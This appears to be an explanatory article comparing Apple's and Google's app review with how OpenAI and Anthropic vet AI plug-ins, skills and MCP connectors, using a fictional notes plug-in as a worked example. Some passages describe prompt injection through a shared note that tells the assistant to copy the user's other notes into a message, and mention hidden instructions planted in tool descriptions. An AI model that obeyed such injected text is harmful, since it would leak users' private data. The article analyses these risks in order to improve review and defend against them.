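# Can Apple's and Google's app review serve as a model for vetting AI plug-ins and GPT-style stores?

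## What is being reviewed: phone apps and AI plug-ins

App review is the set of checks that a software store's operator makes before listing an app or an update. Apple and Google, which run the two main phone app stores, check millions of submissions a year using automatic scans and human reviewers. They also keep monitoring apps after release. Very few users can inspect an app before installing it, so app review does this for them.

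AI companies now run stores too. These stores list additions to AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT that use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. (People usually call an assistant an agent when it also carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software.) A language model on its own can only produce text. Outside developers extend it by writing instructions for a kind of work or by connecting it to a shop, a calendar or a company database. A plug-in, in the broad sense, is any such third-party addition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses the spelling "plugin" for a product it launched in 2023 and has since withdrawn, and for the package format it uses today.

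Someone has to decide which AI plug-ins the public may install, and phone users already know Apple's and Google's app review. Whether it can serve as a model for vetting plug-ins depends largely on what reviewers are given to examine.

### The phone app as a package

Developers submit a phone app to the store as a package, a single file that contains the program's code, its images and a list of the sensitive functions it may use. The package has a digital signature, which is computed from its contents with a secret key. If anyone alters the package afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the phone will not install it. The store may repackage the app for different phones, but it works from the copy it holds. Reviewers and users therefore run essentially the same program.

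Once installed, the app runs in a sandbox, a boundary that the phone's operating system enforces. The app can read its own files but not those of other apps, and it needs the user's permission to access the camera, contacts or location.

Phone app reviewers do not have the whole product either. Many apps are of little use without the developer's servers, and what those servers send can change at any time without a new submission. A shopping app, for example, may load whole screens from the web. But reviewers do have the program on the phone, which sends the requests and displays the answers, and the sandbox confines that program whatever the servers send it.

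### Three kinds of plug-in

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a third party has set up for a particular purpose, usually without writing any code. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists the possible parts: instructions, sample opening prompts, uploaded reference files, built-in functions such as web search, and connections to outside services. The instructions and files sit on OpenAI's own computers, and a reviewer can read them in full. For the outside services, however, OpenAI tells users that it "does not audit or control how those services use or store your data". The submission also doesn't include the language model that carries out the instructions. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the GPTs that relied on it to a similar current one, so a GPT may answer users through a different model from the one the reviewer tested, even if its builder has changed nothing.

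A skill is a package of files that an agent loads to do a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for shared agent software, says a skill contains reusable instructions, scripts and reference material. The central file is a text document that starts with a name and a description and continues in plain prose. One sample skill in OpenAI's developer documentation has two sentences of instructions, which tell the agent to look up documentation through a particular outside server, answer the question and link to the sources. The store can hold all of a skill's files, and in that respect a skill is the plug-in most like a phone app. A scanner can examine the scripts much as it would examine an app's code. The prose is harder to judge because a reviewer also has to work out what a model will do with it. As the sample shows, two innocuous sentences can also leave the main work to a service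 outside the package.

That outside service is often an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common set of rules for connecting AI models to tools and data, and an MCP server offers tools under those rules, usually from the developer's own machines. For each tool, it supplies a tool definition that gives the tool's name, description, and input and output formats. The model uses these definitions to choose a tool and fill in the request. A store's reviewers see a remote MCP server's tool definitions and the responses they get when they test the tools. They do not see the server's code or database, and they cannot see what happens to the data users send. Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, and OpenAI handles those separately as desktop-only plugins.

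Tool definitions have no close counterpart in a phone store. A phone app's description is written for buyers and doesn't affect how the phone works, but a tool definition directly influences the model. Reviewers therefore need to treat it as part of the working product, since a developer can use it to win business or cause trouble. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban text that pushes the model to prefer one plug-in over another, and give "pick_me" and "best" as examples of tool names to avoid.

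### OpenAI's stores, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has opened, merged or replaced its stores several times in under four years, each time changing how much it holds and how much stays with the developer. The first version, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, appeared in 2023 with partners including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. Plugins then ran almost entirely on the developer's own server. The developer also supplied a manifest, a short file that described the service and pointed to its technical documentation. The sample manifest, for a to-do list manager, already had separate descriptions for people and for the model.

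Custom GPTs, by contrast, are hosted mostly by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had made more than 3 million of them in the two months before the store opened in January 2024. Most were never publicly listed. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) counted roughly 17,000 across the store's seven named categories that March, excluding the catch-all "Other". To list a GPT, its builder had to verify a name or a website, and OpenAI used both human and automated review. Su and colleagues also found that many descriptions were too thin to show what a GPT did, and that the store, unlike phone app stores, displayed no user ratings or reviews. According to Coursera's *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI discontinued the 2023 plugins in April 2024.

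Remote services then returned, this time on MCP. In October 2025 OpenAI announced "apps" inside ChatGPT with seven launch partners, again including Expedia (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT apps, embedded Codex coding agent at DevDay*, 2025). Other developers could submit apps for review from 17 December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). In March 2026 OpenAI launched a parallel set of plugins for Codex, its programming agent, but outside developers could not yet publish their own (Neowin, *OpenAI launches Codex plugins to streamline developer workflows*).

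The two lines merged on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI replaced the app directory with a plugin directory, as Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) logged that day. A plugin in the current sense can bundle skills with a connection to an MCP server. Alpic, which sells hosting for such apps, reports in *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP* that existing apps moved across without being resubmitted. The package format is no longer specific to OpenAI. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) describes a common specification that maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published that summer, with Google joining them.

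OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, the products listed in the GPT Store, on every ChatGPT plan and recommends plugins as replacements (*Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*). Personal account holders can no longer create or publish GPTs, and most Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, extended to 11 February 2027 for certain government-grade workspaces and customers with an approved deferral. Other users should find their date in the notice for their own account. Blanco (2026) warns in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, a hosting company's blog post of 2 December, that links to GPTs will stop working on 11 December.

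In early December, people can still use existing GPTs, and OpenAI's help page on GPTs gives no closing date for the store itself. Some owners can move a GPT's instructions and reference files into a plugin, which will pose the same reviewing problems as the GPT did.

### Acme Notes

OpenAI's developer instructions, *Upload and submit your plugin*, include a complete worked example for the new directory. The example is a fictional plug-in, Acme Notes, that searches and summarises the notes a user keeps with a company called Acme. It is simple enough to follow through every stage of review.

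The developer uploads a ZIP file containing a manifest with the name, version and listing text, some icons and a screenshot, a short skill that helps new users get started, and a configuration file that mainly gives the address of Acme's MCP server. The manifest also includes eight trial requests for the reviewer. The plug-in should carry out five of them, such as finding notes about a product launch, and decline the other three: to transfer $100, to delete all the user's notes, and to show notes from a workspace the user has no right to see.

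Suppose a user has installed Acme Notes, signed in to Acme, and asks ChatGPT for notes about the launch. The model matches the request to a tool called search_notes. ChatGPT sends the search terms to Acme's server, along with proof of which Acme account the user has connected. The server searches its database and returns text. The model may then call a second tool, read_note, to fetch a full note before writing the summary the user sees.

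Acme's listing tells users that the plug-in "only accesses notes available to your connected account". Whether that is true depends on code on Acme's server, so a reviewer can't verify it from the ZIP. The reviewer can request somebody else's notes and check that the server denies the request. This test is worth doing, but it is only one observation of a server that Acme controls. The notes themselves can also cause harm. A colleague or an intruder might share a note containing an instruction for the assistant to copy the user's other notes into a message. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text it received as data as if it were an instruction. Neither Acme nor the reviewer will have seen that note when OpenAI approves the plug-in.

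OpenAI thus stores a snapshot of the ZIP and of the tool definitions it last approved. The rest of Acme Notes runs on a live server, which Acme can change without a new submission.

### What makes app review worth having

Review costs the store money and costs honest developers time. Whether users get enough in return depends on four conditions:

1. The reviewer holds what users will run.
2. It behaves for users as it did for the reviewer.
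3. Something limits the damage when the reviewer is wrong.
4. Removal and bans cost the offender something.

An approval covers only the copy that was reviewed, so it doesn't apply if users receive something different. Even when reviewers have the same copy as users, testing may not show how it will behave. OpenAI holds the whole of a custom GPT that consists only of instructions, yet the model can give different answers to the same request, and its answers also depend on the exact wording and on what came earlier in the conversation. Phone reviewers face a related problem with apps that deliberately behave well until the review is over. A plug-in can both vary unpredictably and hide bad behavior during review.

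Reviewers will also make mistakes, approving some submissions that break the rules and rejecting some that follow them. Stricter review usually reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections, and laxer review does the opposite. The phone's sandbox limits the harm from wrong approvals. OpenAI cannot put a sandbox around Acme's server, but it can restrict what the assistant sends there, and Acme's own account permissions restrict what comes back. Even so, the harm may occur elsewhere, since an assistant that can read notes may also be able to send e-mail. When it launched plugins in 2023, OpenAI reported that testers it had asked to attack the system had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent e-mails.

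Penalties matter because good detection is not enough when an attacker can keep retrying under new names without penalty. If reviewers catch nine malicious submissions out of ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer may recognise a package that has come in before, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. OpenAI makes retrying harder by accepting submissions only from individuals and organisations whose identity it has verified. But it does not let plugins sell subscriptions or digital goods, so a banned developer loses less direct income than a phone developer who lives on sales through the store. The banned developer also keeps the server and can offer the same package to any other store that accepts the common format.

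## How Apple and Google review an app

Suppose Acme, the fictional company in OpenAI's worked example, also makes a phone app for reading and searching notes, and submits it to Apple's App Store and Google Play. The two reviews follow roughly the same steps. The main difference is that a person looks at every app submitted to Apple, but at Google only at those that software flags.

Nearly everything the public knows about either process comes from the company that runs it, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. The best evidence on Apple is the *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), the judgment in Epic v. Apple by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It followed a sixteen-day trial in which both sides questioned Apple's executives under oath. Apple also files reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. In March 2026 both companies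 gave written commitments to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Other claims, including most figures for blocked apps, rest only on press announcements and help pages.

### Registering and testing

Acme first has to register as a developer. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give truthful, up-to-date information about themselves and their business. Acme pays a $99 fee and registers for a certificate, which it uses to sign its app. The certificate lets Apple trace malware back to a developer and block code from unknown sources. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments as fraudulent in 2025 and accepted over 306,000 new developers. It doesn't explain how Apple identified the fraudulent enrolments.

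Google charges a registration fee too, and verifies its developers' identities. In late 2023 it asked account holders to choose a deadline for verification and announced that anyone opening a new personal account would have to test an app before publishing it (Google, 2023). According to *How to Upload App to Google Play & Pass Review*, by the testing company QAwerk, at least 12 people must take part in a closed test for 14 days in a row.

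Google presented the rule as a way to improve apps. It reported that apps using its testing tools had, on average, three times the installs and three times the use of other apps. Testing may not have caused the difference, because careful developers probably test more anyway. The rule also makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, because each new personal account now requires a dozen testers and a two-week wait. Google also planned to open identity verification during 2026 to developers who distribute Android apps outside its store.

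Developers can use TestFlight, Apple's optional testing service, to give an unfinished app to outside testers, but Apple checks the software first. In 2025 Apple blocked more than 2.5 million TestFlight submissions over fraud or security concerns, which is more than the number of App Store submissions it rejected that year for any reason. Apple doesn't say how many TestFlight submissions it received, or how many of the blocked ones were repeat attempts. Still, the figure suggests that Apple stops a lot of suspicious software before it reaches the main review.

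Google also helps developers find problems before they submit. One tool warns them about possible rule violations as they write code, and Google is aiming for 30 per cent fewer violations of the relevant kinds among developers who use it. More tests run when Acme prepares its submission. According to Google's *Detect app issues early with pre-review checks*, these take at most 15 minutes and look for problems such as missing declarations and frequent crashes on particular phones. Acme must fix some of the problems before it can continue, but it can override other warnings by choosing "Proceed anyway". An app can pass all these tests and still fail the review, which is more thorough.

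### What the developer submits

Along with the package, Acme supplies a description, screenshots and answers to questions about age ratings and privacy. Because users have to sign in to see their notes, Acme must also give the reviewer a working demo account and keep its servers running during the review. If Acme has legal or security reasons not to share an account, Apple may agree to a demonstration mode inside the app. Apple also wants specific descriptions of every new feature in the notes for the reviewer and will reject generic ones. In its advice to first-time publishers, Google also asks for login details and warns that it may reject an app it can't get into.

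So the reviewer sees Acme's service as it runs that day, through an account Acme has prepared, but can't see what Acme's servers do with the notes.

### Apple's review

Apple scans each submission for known malware. It also uses dynamic analysis, in which software runs the app and monitors what it does. Apple says AI helps it identify complex malicious patterns, compare apps for similarity and flag potentially problematic changes in updates. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the submissions that most need attention. Apple gives no accuracy figures for these tools, so their contribution remains the company's own claim.

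The human step is better documented. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing required by EU law, states that every app and update goes through both automated and human review before publication. The filing covers only the App Store in the EU, but Apple makes a similar promise worldwide. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, reviewers compare the description and screenshots with the app, check whether it asks for sensitive data it doesn't need, and look more closely at apps for children. A reviewer given Acme's app would presumably sign in, search the sample notes and, if the app asked for the user's location, ask why a note-reading app needed it.

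None of these documents specifies how long a reviewer spends on an app or which parts of it the reviewer has to open. The 9.1 million submissions in 2025 work out at about 25,000 a day. In *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), its undertakings to the CMA, Apple aims to decide 90 per cent of submissions within 24 hours. Many reviews must therefore be short, though Acme could expect a longer one if its app raised an unfamiliar problem.

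If Apple approves the app, Acme can release it immediately or on a date it chooses. Apple delivers the app with cryptographic protection against tampering. After release, software continues to check the app for malware and changed functions, and scans users' reviews for complaints. Apple says that when the software flags a published app, a person decides whether to act.

### What Apple rejected in 2025

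Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* records 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23 per cent. Roughly 1.2 million of the rejections were new apps and nearly 800,000 were updates. Apple sorts the reasons by the section of its guidelines that the submission broke:

| Section of the guidelines | Rejections citing it | Share of rejected submissions | Examples of what it covers |
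|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% | crashes, unfinished apps, inaccurate descriptions, hidden features |
| Legal | 495,673 | 24% | privacy, intellectual property, gambling |
| Design | 415,532 | 20% | copycats, spam, apps that do too little |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% | payments and subscriptions |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% | offensive content, risk of physical harm |
| Other | 4,145 | 0.2% | |

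The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one submission can break rules in several sections.

Performance problems outnumber safety problems by almost nine to one, which suggests that much of app review is quality control. But the section headings are a little misleading, because Apple puts its rule against hidden features under Performance and most of its privacy rules under Legal. Apple reports rejecting more than 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, so privacy probably accounts for most of the Legal figure. The table also has no separate line for malware.

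Only some of the Performance rejections were for deception. Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features and over 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or otherwise misleading users. Even if Apple counted all of these under Performance, which is unlikely because spam and copycats belong under Design, about 960,000 Performance rejections would remain. Those would be for faults such as crashes, missing content and dead links.

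Developers can fix many of these faults. Apple approved 387,087 submissions in 2025 after an earlier rejection. That equals 18 per cent of the rejections, but the share of rejected apps that Apple eventually approved is probably higher, since it may reject the same app several times first. A rejection might therefore mean only that Acme has to fix a broken link. The figures don't show how many rejections were mistakes by Apple.

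### Epic v. Apple: what human reviewers add

Human review costs much more than scanning, and in Epic v. Apple the two sides disagreed about how much security it adds. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, was challenging Apple's refusal to let iPhone users get apps from other stores or directly from developers. Apple argued that its control over distribution kept users safe. To assess that argument, the court had to separate what the App Store does for security from what the phone does on its own. It counted at least four layers of protection against malware:

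1. Scanning programs compare software with known malware.
2. Developers register for a certificate and sign their code with it.
3. The sandbox stops an app from doing anything the user has not authorised.
4. The App Store runs its own automated scans and human review.

The dispute was about the fourth. The operating system or related software on the device carries out the first three, so they work wherever an app comes from.

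James Mickens, Epic's security expert, thought app review added little security. He defined security as stopping an app from taking unauthorised actions or stealing data. By that definition, the operating system provides the essential protection through the sandbox and its permission requests, and review only double-checks it. Review also covers matters such as privacy and legal compliance, which Mickens did not count as security.

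Apple's expert, Aviel Rubin, used a wider definition that included privacy, reliability and honesty. His examples were a children's app that requests a home address, a tic-tac-toe game that requests access to the camera and microphone, and a developer who lies about what an app does. Such apps may never do anything unauthorised, because the user has agreed to everything. Rubin argued that it was unwise to let people download malicious apps and only then try to deny those apps permissions.

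The court found that review helped under both definitions. Under Mickens's narrower one, the weak point was the user. People often grant the operating system's permission requests by mistake, and attackers can trick them into it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, described malware that poses as a dating app and asks to see the user's photos. Once it has access, it encrypts the photos and demands a ransom. The user loses the photos even though the sandbox worked as designed. Epic did not explain how an operating system could prevent this.

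The judge also relied on two industry reports from 2020. Nokia found that malware reached smartphones mainly through apps disguised as something else. PurpleSec, a security firm, reported that 98 per cent of cyberattacks depend on manipulating people. The Nokia report is more relevant, because the PurpleSec figure covers cyberattacks in general.

The court then described how human reviewers can counter such tricks. They confirm that an app matches its marketing description, which catches malware posing as a free copy of Microsoft Word, for example. They also check that the app's permissions suit its purpose, and may reject a tic-tac-toe game that asks for health data. The court called these tasks "straightforward" but found that a computer or operating system could not perform them. It also noted testimony that Apple's reviewers had found new kinds of threat and well-hidden features that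 the automated tools had missed. Rubin explained that such tools look for signs of past threats and so do less well against new ones.

The experts disagreed less about the wider definition. Mickens accepted that a computer has no general way to tell whether the words a user types into an app are private, and that human review could help with this. He thought Apple did the job badly, but his only evidence was a newspaper report about tracking in popular apps. He had not considered scams and copycat apps, and he conceded he might value human review more if they counted.

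Neither side had measured the benefit of app review. Epic presented examples of bad apps that had got through, but the court gave them little weight because they did not show how many more there would have been without review. For Apple, Federighi testified that Macs had a malware problem compared with iPhones, but he acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on Macs, and the court gave his testimony little weight as well. The trial therefore produced a convincing account of how a reviewer can stop deception, but no estimate of how often reviewers do so.

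The finding that software cannot do the reviewer's job also dates from 2021. AI models can now read a store description, operate an app and compare the two, so a store could try to automate the check. Apple has added AI to its process, but in its 2025 filing it still said that people review every app and update.

The court agreed with Apple that review was valuable but did not accept that it required a single store. On Macs, developers can distribute their own software after Apple has automatically scanned it and "notarized" it as safe. The court saw no reason why Apple could not add human checks to this process for iPhone apps and then return approved apps to their developers to distribute. Federighi confirmed that this was possible.

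Apple now notarizes iPhone apps that developers distribute outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan, but it applies only some of its guidelines to them. The rules on accurate descriptions, hidden features and sharing personal data still apply, but most of the rules on offensive content do not. AI stores could divide review in a similar way. Several of them can accept the same plug-in package, so one reviewer could check it for honesty and safety for all of them, and each store could then apply its own standards of taste.

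### Google's review

Google's *Play's existing practices and policies relating to app review* (2026), written for the CMA, describes a two-stage review. Automated systems, some of which use machine learning, screen every app and update for possible violations. If they find that a submission needs human review, a trained reviewer examines it using detailed guidelines and escalates unclear cases. By this account, Google can publish an app that no person has opened if the software finds nothing wrong with it.

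The same document refers to 10,000 safety checks on every app and update before publication. It doesn't list them or define a check, which could be anything from looking for a missing link to running the whole app. The number therefore gives little idea of how thorough the screening is.

Google first used software to review apps and added human reviewers later. MacRumors' *Google Now Manually Reviews Play Store Submissions* (2015) described Google's quick automatic process as a major advantage over Apple's slower one. In March 2015 Google announced that a team of experts had been reviewing apps for several months. In eWeek's *Google to review Android apps before allowing them on Play*, a company executive explained that software screened apps for malware, sexual content and copyright violations before the team got involved. Android Authority's *Google now manually reviewing apps submitted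 to Play Store* said the change should help developers who had suffered from "undiscerning algorithms".

Some of this coverage gave the impression that people would now look at every app. When Google extended its review process in 2019, Android Police's *Google Play expands store app review* (2019) found it unclear whether people or software examined most submissions. Google would say only that people took part in every "sensitive decision". It gave the CMA a much clearer account in 2026, saying that people review the submissions its software sends them. Apple, by contrast, had people vetting every app from early on, and evidence in the Epic trial showed that it adopted automated review after Google did.

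In its report on 2025, Google announced that it had added its latest generative AI models to the review process to help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. Google's *Enforcement Process* explains that automated models remove some content that breaks the rules and send the rest to people when a decision depends on context. The reviewers' decisions then help to train the models. Google's own pages therefore don't support TechSpot's interpretation of the announcement, which was that people still make the final decision to approve or reject an app.

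People at Google thus make the final decision on difficult cases, while software can approve or reject simpler ones. Google does not publish what share of cases each decides. It is also unclear whether the new generative models ever reject an app themselves or only advise reviewers.

This matters for the kind of deception that concerned the court in Epic v. Apple. Google warns new publishers that it may reject an app that lacks a feature mentioned in its description, but it doesn't say whether a person or software checks for this. If no person opens the app, only software can do the check, and the court thought software could not. Google also reports that it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. The judge had credited human reviewers with a similar check on permissions, but Google's figure doesn't separate what people caught from what software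 caught.

Google keeps checking Acme's app in the store after approving it. Android phones also have a built-in scanner, Google Play Protect, which examines apps from Google Play and elsewhere. An app that no person reviewed before release may therefore still go through another automated check on the user's phone.

### What Google's figures can show

In 2025 Google prevented more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules from being published, and it banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Both numbers have fallen since 2023. The German technology site Heise puts the number of blocked apps at 2.28 million in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024. Banned accounts fell faster, from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024, and then dropped by about half in 2025.

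Google attributes the decline to deterrence, arguing that developers submit fewer bad apps because of its identity checks, required testing and pre-review checks. This is plausible, and developers now fix some honest mistakes before review that once led to a rejection. But the numbers would also fall if more bad apps were getting through unnoticed. An outsider would need to know how many harmful apps developers submitted and how many such apps users later encountered to tell these explanations apart, and the announcement includes neither figure.

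These figures are also not enough to calculate a rejection rate comparable to Apple's 23 per cent. Google (2026) told the CMA that it reviews millions of apps and updates a month, in less than a day on average, but it gave no exact total. The two companies also count differently. Apple counts rejected submissions, so an app that fails three times counts three times, while Google reports the number of apps it kept out of the store. Google promised the CMA twice-yearly figures on submissions and rejection rates, with the first report due by 30 September 2026.

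## How AI plug-in stores check a submission

OpenAI's procedure for its plugin directory is much like Apple's or Google's for a phone app. Acme proves who it is, uploads a package, fixes what the automatic checks find, gives the reviewer a login and waits for a decision. OpenAI never receives the program on Acme's server, so it adds three steps. It makes Acme prove that it controls the server's web address, it copies the server's tool definitions, and it asks Acme for trial requests that a reviewer can run.

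### The developer and the package

Acme first goes through OpenAI's identity check, which has separate routes for individuals and businesses, as OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains. The directory shows the name from Acme's verified identity, so Acme can't impersonate a better-known company by putting that company's name in the manifest.

An Acme employee then uploads the ZIP, and software checks its form. OpenAI lists well over a hundred possible submission errors, most of them mundane, such as a display name longer than 30 characters or an archive larger than 100 MB. A rule more relevant to safety bars packages for the directory from containing lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. A developer whose plug-in depends on hooks can still distribute it outside the directory, and users can install it by hand in the desktop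 version of Codex.

Software also examines the listing text and the skill that helps new users get started. The listing may not advertise prices, disparage competitors or make unverifiable claims. Every skill has to pass a safety and security scan, which can take up to two hours. OpenAI doesn't explain how the scan works, but its guidelines ban plug-in text meant to obtain secrets, conceal what the plug-in does or override the platform's safeguards, even if the developer has encoded or disguised it.

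Acme sees the findings before it submits, and OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT or Codex to explain them and propose corrections. Like Google's pre-review checks, this early feedback helps honest developers avoid a rejection. It also shows a dishonest developer which wording the scanner flags, and that developer can keep uploading new wording until something passes. Acme must fix some problems before it can continue, but it can send other findings to the review team unresolved.

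### The server

Acme next connects its MCP server. OpenAI's submission portal generates a token, a unique string of characters, which Acme must publish at a set location on the server's domain or an eligible parent domain. OpenAI checks for that exact string to confirm that whoever submitted the plug-in controls the domain. Acme then signs in so that OpenAI's software can reach the tools.

Like the digital signature on a phone app, the token ties the product to a known developer. But it covers only the server's address, so Acme could replace all the code on the server the next day and the proof would still be valid. OpenAI is stricter about changes to the address. If Acme moves the server to a different host, it has to submit a new plug-in and go through review again.

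Once the server is connected, software copies its tool definitions into Acme's draft, along with the tools' sign-in requirements, labels showing whether each tool only reads data or can change it, and any general instructions the server gives the model. OpenAI reviews this snapshot.

The snapshot helps a reviewer only if it is complete. Suppose a developer offered a single tool called run_command, which accepted the name of any other operation and carried it out. The reviewer would read one vague definition, and the model could later use functions that nobody had reviewed. OpenAI therefore requires a separate tool for each operation and bans general-purpose tools that give access to unlisted ones. The rule resembles Apple's ban on hidden features but is harder to enforce, because Apple can search the app package, while OpenAI sees only the tools the server lists.

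### The reviewer's materials

Acme must also give the review team a test account filled with sample data. The login must work immediately, without a text-message code, a confirmation e-mail or access to a company network. Acme enters the login details separately, because OpenAI refuses packages that contain them, and keeps the account working for later reviews. Apple and Google ask for much the same. Because the developer creates the account in all three stores, the developer's server can recognise when a reviewer is using it.

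The eight trial requests come next. This is how one of each kind looks in OpenAI's example:

| | Request to carry out | Request to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find notes by topic | Access outside the connected account |
| Request | "Find my notes about the launch." | "Show notes from a workspace I cannot access." |
| Tool the model should call | search_notes | not given |
| Expected result | Launch notes that the account may open, with links to the sources | not given |
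| Supporting material | A launch brief and an example of the right result | none |

The blanks in the last column are in the original. OpenAI tells developers to explain why the plug-in should decline and what it should do instead, but the package format requires only a description and a request for these cases, and the three in the example contain nothing more. The reviewer has to decide whether an error message, a polite refusal or an empty list counts as a pass.

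Some of the five positive cases test for invented answers, a fault that phone reviewers rarely have to consider. In one, the plug-in must list the action items in the kickoff notes "without inventing owners or deadlines". In another, the user asks about Project Northstar, on which the test account has no notes, and the plug-in should report that it found nothing.

The negative cases test less of Acme's own work. Acme Notes can only search and read, so when a reviewer asks it to transfer $100 or delete every note, the outcome depends mostly on ChatGPT. Only the request for another workspace's notes tests a limit that Acme's server must enforce. Acme also wrote all eight cases and was supposed to run them before submitting, so they show at most that the plug-in works as its developer intended.

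A video walkthrough shows the same cases, so the reviewer can compare it with the live result. Acme adds release notes and links to its website, support page, privacy policy and terms of service. Finally, it makes policy declarations and submits the draft.

It is hard to tell how much of the review people do. OpenAI describes a review team that needs to test the plug-in and sends feedback by e-mail. Elsewhere the company says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". Acme can expect a person or software to use its test account, but OpenAI, unlike Apple, doesn't promise that a person will look at every submission.

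### Grounds for rejection

OpenAI lists common reasons for rejecting a plug-in with an MCP server, but it doesn't give figures as Apple does. One reason is that the reviewer can't connect, for example because the address is wrong, the password has expired, or the login requires a code that only the developer's staff receive. Phone app reviewers reject apps for the same reason.

Another is that a trial request produces the wrong result. The answer might be incorrect, contain irrelevant material or fail to display properly. Each request has to work in every version of ChatGPT and Codex that will offer the plug-in. OpenAI tells developers to fix any mismatch and, where necessary, to rewrite the requests and expected results to make them unambiguous. That is fair if the original request was unclear, but it also lets a developer turn a failure into a pass by substituting an easier request.

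OpenAI also rejects plug-ins that return personal data their privacy policies don't mention. Suppose search_notes returns each author's e-mail address and an internal account number along with the notes. If Acme's policy doesn't mention them, OpenAI may refuse the plug-in. OpenAI advises developers to make a few realistic requests, list all user-related data in the responses, including data left in for debugging, and remove whatever the user's request doesn't need. A reviewer can also compare the responses with the privacy policy without seeing the server's code. But this only shows what Acme sends to ChatGPT, not what it records or shares elsewhere.

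The remaining common reason is a wrong label on a tool, such as calling it read-only when it can send a message.

If OpenAI approves Acme Notes, Acme decides when to publish it. Users can then find it through a direct link or by searching for its name, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it for promotion. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the company also works with selected developers to review plug-ins for quality, reliability and usefulness. It gives those plug-ins an "OpenAI Verified" badge, but tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security and privacy reviews.

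### Skills-only plug-ins and custom GPTs

If Acme submitted only the skill, without the server, there would be no domain to verify, no tools to scan, and no need for trial requests or a video. The plug-in would still need a verified publisher, an acceptable listing and a successful skill scan. OpenAI says skills-only plug-ins may face further eligibility requirements, but doesn't specify them.

It makes sense to drop the server checks, but it is harder to justify dropping the trial requests. A few would help here too, since a skill can instruct the model badly without containing anything a security scanner would recognise.

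Custom GPTs go through an even simpler check. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that a builder may have to choose a category, complete a profile and confirm that the GPT follows the rules. Personal account holders could verify their profiles through billing details or by proving that they own a domain. Each public action, a connection the builder defines between the GPT and an outside service, needs a link to a privacy policy. OpenAI may then check the GPT automatically before publishing it.

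Under these instructions, developers don't have to provide a test account or trial requests. The instructions don't mention human reviewers either, although OpenAI announced a mix of human and automated review when the GPT Store opened. Custom GPTs are being phased out, so the change will soon matter only for comparison with the newer directory, where developers who bring a server must meet considerably more requirements.

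### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic, maker of the AI assistant Claude, has one procedure for MCP servers, which it calls connectors, and another for packages of files, which it calls plugins. Acme would go through both to offer its server and its skill.

To submit the server, Acme goes through ten steps in Anthropic's portal. It connects the server, checks the list of tools the portal imports, and fills in the listing, intended uses, company details and sign-in method. It states whether it controls the underlying service or passes requests to somebody else's, and whether the connector handles health data or sponsored content. It then confirms that it has run every tool itself, accepts seven policy statements and submits. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can apply.

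Software scans the submission for policy compliance. If it passes, Anthropic by default lists it as a "Community" connector, and Claude shows users a warning before they connect that nobody has reviewed it in depth. Anthropic's directory policy requires a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, but Anthropic tells developers not to enter any login details in the portal. A reviewer asks for them by e-mail only if the connector is considered for the higher "Verified" label. A Community connector can therefore apparently go live before anyone at Anthropic has signed in to the service.

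Reviewers test each of a connector's tools before Anthropic gives it the Verified label. Anthropic chooses candidates automatically from connectors flagged as highly useful to Claude users, and developers can't apply. Human reviewers therefore see the connectors that look popular or valuable, whereas Google's system for phone apps sends them the submissions that look suspicious. Anthropic's approach tests the tools users are most likely to want, but it does less to catch malicious connectors with small audiences, so catching those depends on the automatic scan. Anthropic acknowledges that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change the tools afterwards.

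Both companies are more cautious about services that give each customer a different server address. OpenAI accepts these services only from trusted developers it already has a relationship with, and Anthropic publishes them only as Verified connectors. The caution is reasonable because testing one customer's server does not test the others.

Anthropic's published criteria are more detailed than its screening of Community connectors might suggest. It rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, promote products, interfere with other tools or direct Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from an outside source. Like OpenAI, it refuses catch-all tools. Developers must split a tool that can both read and alter data into at least two tools, even if its description explains the difference. The rules apply to every connector, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rules its automatic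 scan can enforce.

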